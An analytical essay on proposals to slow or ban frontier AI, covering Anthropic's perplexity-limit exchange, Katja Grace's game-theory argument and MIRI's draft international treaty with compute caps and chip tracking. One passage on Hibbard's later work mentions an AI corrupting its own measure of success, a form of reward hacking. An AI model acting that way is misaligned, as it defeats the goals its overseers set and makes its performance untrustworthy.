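Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit, for example, could stop improving its model's predictions and put all its computing into rewarding the model for completing tasks. The model would become a much more capable agent while its perplexity stayed the same or even got worse.

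The exchange is about the best result that informal pressure has produced. Two fierce competitors publicly discussed how to slow themselves down, and one released data that the other could use. Experts found a flaw in the proposed rule within five days, far faster than a legislature would have. But neither company accepted a limit, and limiting those two would not have held back Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. The companies also had the same problem as lawmakers, who want a number that anyone can check but keep finding that the one they chose measures the wrong thing.

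Developers also try to shape the laws that would replace informal pressure. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. This is one critic's reading, but it illustrates Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning that interest groups would bend AI legislation to their own ends. It also counts against the idea that the most safety-minded companies will always ask for the strictest rules.

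Many campaigners have concluded that voluntary measures need a law behind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September, accusing companies of not being fully open about accidents with unreleased models. They argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Europe offers some support for combining voluntary measures with law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. A company that refuses to join the Paris Call risks only its reputation.

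Developers' restraint is hard to judge when they lose little by it. A better test of whether trust is enough is how they act when a model fails their own published standard and a rival is about to release something comparable. Independent auditors with access to internal records could identify every such case and compare how often companies delayed release with and without a binding rule. Similar rates would support Yudkowsky's preference for informal pressure, but if companies delayed only when a law required it, his argument would depend on restraint that competition prevents.

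## How the people who made these arguments later judged them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, now campaign for the kind of worldwide ban he called nearly impossible in 2001. They have come to think governments could enforce one, because training a frontier model takes specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. They still believe that better methods will make AI cheap, that one defector could kill everybody, and that no official can tell whether an advanced AI is safe. Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel continue to oppose a halt.

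### Why the movement dismissed slowing down

As late as 2022, people who feared that AI would cause human extinction seldom discussed trying to slow its development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the research project AI Impacts, tried to work out why. She described a community that had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and had then given up, but still thought it delusional to ask large numbers of people to stop building the dangerous kind.

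Many of the reasons Grace had heard match the early arguments that slowing down would hold back the careful and let the reckless win, that coordinating the whole world was hopeless, and that regulators did not understand advanced AI. Newer reasons included not wanting to offend friends who worked at AI companies and thinking that fast progress now would make later progress smoother. Grace also suspected that people had motives they were less ready to defend, such as hoping to live to see the benefits and not wanting to sound like Luddites.

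She thought, though not confidently, that the community tended to treat any force, however small, as unlimited. People counted a delay that could not last forever as no delay, and a rule that would not stop every dangerous project as worthless. This fairly describes how Yudkowsky had argued against Joy, and it explains why he said so little about buying time in his scheme of strategies.

In response to the claim that nobody can resist a valuable technology, Grace listed technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence about AI because few of the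 technologies offered a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.

She also questioned whether AI is really an arms race, and made her point with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But building may also cause a catastrophe that costs each side 10. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. When the rival holds back, building is worth

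9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 45 per cent. When the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back, so it is better as long as *p* is below 90 per cent.

| Chance that building causes a catastrophe | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
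| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace invented the payoffs, and they make extinction no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, the 45 per cent in the table falls to about 8 per cent, while the 90 per cent stays the same. So for most estimates of the danger, each side would want to do whatever the other does. Governments in that position could stop out of self-interest, but each would need good evidence that the other had stopped.

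The essay helped make slowing AI a respectable goal. One reader who had been hesitant about an early draft later recalled that many people changed their strategies around the time it appeared. The same reader worried that campaigners had begun to rely on complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, which would also count against many useful technologies. Another objection was that chips would keep improving during a delay, so progress might speed up suddenly when the delay ended. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point in 2001, and it is a good argument against a pause that leaves chip production alone.

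### From alignment research to a worldwide ban

MIRI lost confidence in its own research before it turned to politics. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Its staff spent the next two years looking for another plan. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

Three months after Grace's essay, Yudkowsky's *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country defied the agreement, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

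The institute followed in January 2024, when its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research and made an international agreement to halt progress its main aim. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a project or the whole field later. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI published a draft treaty that November.

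Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI on ways to verify AI agreements, disagreed with the change. She wanted the institute to keep research at its centre and to develop safety standards that regulators could use. Over the following one to three years, she expected persuading the people who run AI laboratories to achieve more than new laws would.

### New evidence, despair or a change in public mood

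MIRI gave two reasons for changing its strategy. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, attended a Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their estimates of the probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same two reasons, neither of which was about hardware.

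Despair about technical work seems to have mattered most in changing MIRI's view of regulation, which could look better as the alternatives got worse even if its own prospects hadn't improved. Someone answering for the institute in the comments on its strategy wrote that, without the premise that researchers would fail to make AI safe in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". MIRI also said that the difficulty of enforcing a treaty had seemed so obvious that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in technical work.

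Hardware became prominent once MIRI had to explain how a ban would work. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) summarised the proposal as collecting the expensive chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres, under international supervision. He wrote that chips are the limiting resource for AI, since there is plenty of land for data centres and Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips. In 2008 he had dismissed controls on supercomputers because laptops would soon catch up. Each of the three explanations is therefore partly right, since MIRI wanted a ban out of despair, thought one was politically possible because of the public's reaction, and could propose a way to enforce it because chips were concentrated.

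The surprise of GPT-4 may connect these reasons. It led some MIRI staff to think that world-destroying AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. That made the danger seem nearer, but it also weakened the old belief that AI still required an insight nobody could monitor. If present methods are enough, the computers needed to scale them up are an obvious thing to control.

Yudkowsky's opinion of politicians improved too. In the 2026 essay he recalled telling the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. The backers later added a clause to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. He wrote that politicians were sometimes "a lot more sensible" than libertarian writing had led him to believe decades earlier. This is one anecdote about a proposal, and is weak evidence of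 how well officials would run an inspection agency.

He also changed how he argued from the history of nuclear weapons, though without any comparable new evidence. In 2001 he had challenged advocates of relinquishment to get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons first. In 2026 he cited the same history as grounds for hope, because countries had slowed the spread of these weapons far more than many people in the 1940s and 1950s expected, and had done it without a world dictatorship. The record had become slightly worse in the meantime, since North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, but he now judged it by whether governments had prevented most countries from building a bomb. That standard is closer to what a ban on superintelligence requires, because nobody would have to give up a superintelligence they already owned.

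He also stopped trusting the ablest researchers. In 2026 he wrote that the founders of AI companies and their investors "have been selected to be blind to difficulties", since people who see the difficulties do not start such companies. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports that he called OpenAI's management worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's staff better, but added that "all of them should be treated the same way by the law".

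MIRI's history gave Yudkowsky a reason to doubt selective support, his old preference for helping the right technology arrive first. A passage from the 2025 book, reproduced in a LessWrong *Book Review*, describes effects of MIRI's work that its authors now regard "with ambivalence or regret". MIRI introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder at a conference it organised. Sam Altman once said that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Those companies might well have appeared anyway, but MIRI's warnings about powerful AI had helped to interest people in building it.

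### What the draft agreement would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft agreement. The draft has fifteen articles and begins with the United States and China, which would persuade or press other countries to join.

| Activity | Limit in the draft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
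| Training without oversight | Up to 10²² operations | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| Training with prior approval and monitoring | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Up to two years on 16 H100s |
| Any larger new training run | Prohibited above 10²⁴ operations | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of an existing model | Prohibited above 10²³ operations | A tenth of the limit for a new model |
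| Connected chips outside a monitored site | 16 H100 equivalents | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

The limit for new models is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below what the leading models of 2025 used, because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A technical body could allow exceptions, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

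Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster above the limit into a declared site. A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could also fit slow network cables between chips. These would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

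The plan depends on the fact that only a few countries can make advanced chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft controls hardware because software is much harder to monitor. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the agreement would get neither chips nor the machines to make them. In 2008 Yudkowsky had judged halting a technology impossible because it would need everyone's consent. But a coalition that includes the chip-making countries could use its control of the supply to stop most others from building frontier AI without their consent.

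MIRI's draft closely resembles the rule Hibbard offered Yudkowsky in 2003, which also limited computing power and required inspections of computer centres and checks at chip factories. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, only 16 times Hibbard's. The draft leaves out the part Yudkowsky attacked, which set the goals developers had to give an AI.

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a court could check only things that did not guarantee safety, and the draft's omission of licensing shows that this belief survived. Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a solution because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make an advanced AI share human values. MIRI worried in 2024 that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to proceed. Soares suggested enhancing human intelligence instead, partly because officials could more easily judge whether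 that had worked. The draft mostly gives inspectors things they can check, such as numbers of chips and operations, and does not ask them to certify that a superintelligence is safe.

The drafters also accept that nobody can recall published software. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters would let people keep using those models and try to prevent only large modifications. They judged in August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement needs rechecking now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's code, and a ban that began today might have to restrict how people use models as well as how they train them.

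### The old worry about cheap AI

The draft by Scher and colleagues reflects Yudkowsky's concern that dangerous AI would become easier to build over time. It would ban or closely supervise research on better training methods for general AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. They called these restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but thought that limiting computing power alone would fail.

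They expected ordinary progress alone to make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective. Using an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, they warned that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to 1.8 years of ordinary progress (log 7.2 ÷ log 3). An approach unlike current methods might need far less computation still and arrive with little warning.

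If research continued, the limits would fail within about a decade by the draft's own numbers. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 1,000 times as many operations as the limit allows. If better methods cut the operations needed threefold each year, they would close that gap in 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3). Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could then match the model in two years of illegal training. If the computing power that a dollar buys also kept growing 49 per cent a year, those 16 H100 equivalents would by then cost about $40,000 instead of $500,000. After 10.5 years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match the model.

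Limits on computing might slow the research too, because laboratories test many ideas on big machines. But the transformer is a discouraging example. The largest training run in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one four-hundredth of what the draft would allow without oversight. Researchers could check how typical this is by finding the smallest experiment that would have revealed each major advance since then. If most advances needed runs above 10²², chip controls would already limit much of the research, and governments could restrict it more lightly in other ways.

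A research ban has the weakness McGinnis identified in Joy's oath, since nobody can say in advance which discoveries will lead to advanced AI. The draft leaves that decision to a research division, which could change what the ban covers as it learned more. The draft is modeled on the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The drafters acknowledge that it is unsettled whether that rule is constitutional. They expect enforcement to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That is still many people to monitor, and a good idea can come from someone outside the group.

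### One defector

Yudkowsky still thinks that a partial ban saves nobody. In the 2026 essay he wrote that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only postpone the deaths slightly, not reduce them by 5 per cent. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps two years. They counted only the time the next developer would need to reach the 2025 frontier, since nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

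Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end in cyberattacks or military strikes. If North Korea stole chips to build an unmonitored data centre, for example, Yudkowsky would have the United States and China warn that they were afraid for their lives and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He did not expect North Korea to reply with nuclear weapons, but he thought the risk that it might should not stop the two countries from acting. Leaders would make that threat convincingly only if they shared his estimate of the risk from AI.

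He distinguished lawful force sharply from private violence, which he opposed. He wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He thought people can predict lawful force and avoid it by obeying a known rule. He also thought an attack on one executive or company would change nothing, because others would take their place.

The draft would have the most trouble handling a violation by one of its two founders, the United States and China. They would be the first members of its governing council, which approves surprise inspections and generally acts by consensus, so an accused member could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country would therefore keep using its own intelligence services, and could also withdraw with a year's notice. Those services would not find every site. The drafters expected to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they were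 unsure about sites with 1,000 and thought that finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult, while the draft's legal limit is 16.

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist. They proposed introducing the plan in stages, beginning with tracking chips domestically and sharing information about large training runs. These early stages would be useful even to governments that never adopted a ban, because they would show how much inspectors can find.

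### People who still oppose a halt

In 2023, Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He thought the criterion was too vague, feared that those who paused would fall behind those who did not, and did not want to delay benefits in medicine, education and energy. He had taken much the same position in his reply to Joy, where he also preferred narrow safeguards to a broad halt. A limit defined by a number of computing operations addresses his complaint about vagueness. Effective inspections would reduce the risk of falling behind, but a ban on general models would still mean losing some of the benefits he described, even with exceptions for medical AI.

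Goertzel disagrees more fundamentally, because he doubts that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In his review of the 2025 book, he argued that an AI's values depend heavily on how people design and raise it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had treated intelligence too much as just the ability to achieve goals. He has long worked on AI that runs on a decentralised network, and he regards control by a few companies or governments as a danger in itself. The draft agreement would concentrate chips in supervised sites and restrict research on decentralised training, so it would outlaw part of the approach he considers safer.

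Its drafters conceded that governments could abuse the powers it gives them to track researchers and monitor computers, but argued that the present course is worse because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under surveillance long before it gave them much protection.

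Hibbard changed his mind more about AI design than about politics. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he dropped the idea of rewarding an AI for signs of human happiness. He proposed instead that an AI should judge outcomes by a learned model of human values, with safeguards to stop it from corrupting its measure of success. He still treated AI as a political question that the public should help decide. He had accepted much of the criticism that Yudkowsky's institute made of his technical proposal, and the institute had moved towards his view of government.

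People's views of a ban depend mostly on how likely they think disaster is. One reader of the *TIME* article wrote on LessWrong that most people would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent, but would join him if it were 50 per cent or more. The reader also feared that a halt would delay treatments for ageing, as More had in 2000. A reviewer in Lawfare judged the central thesis of the 2025 book unproven. Scher and colleagues tried to make their case rely less on agreement about the risk by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

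In the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy, a critic who had argued with the institute since 2011 wrote that it had once been overconfident that it could quickly build a safe AI, and was probably now overconfident that nobody could. The critic still put the chance of disaster from a failure to make AI safe at about one half, and thought that was more than enough to justify something like a pause.
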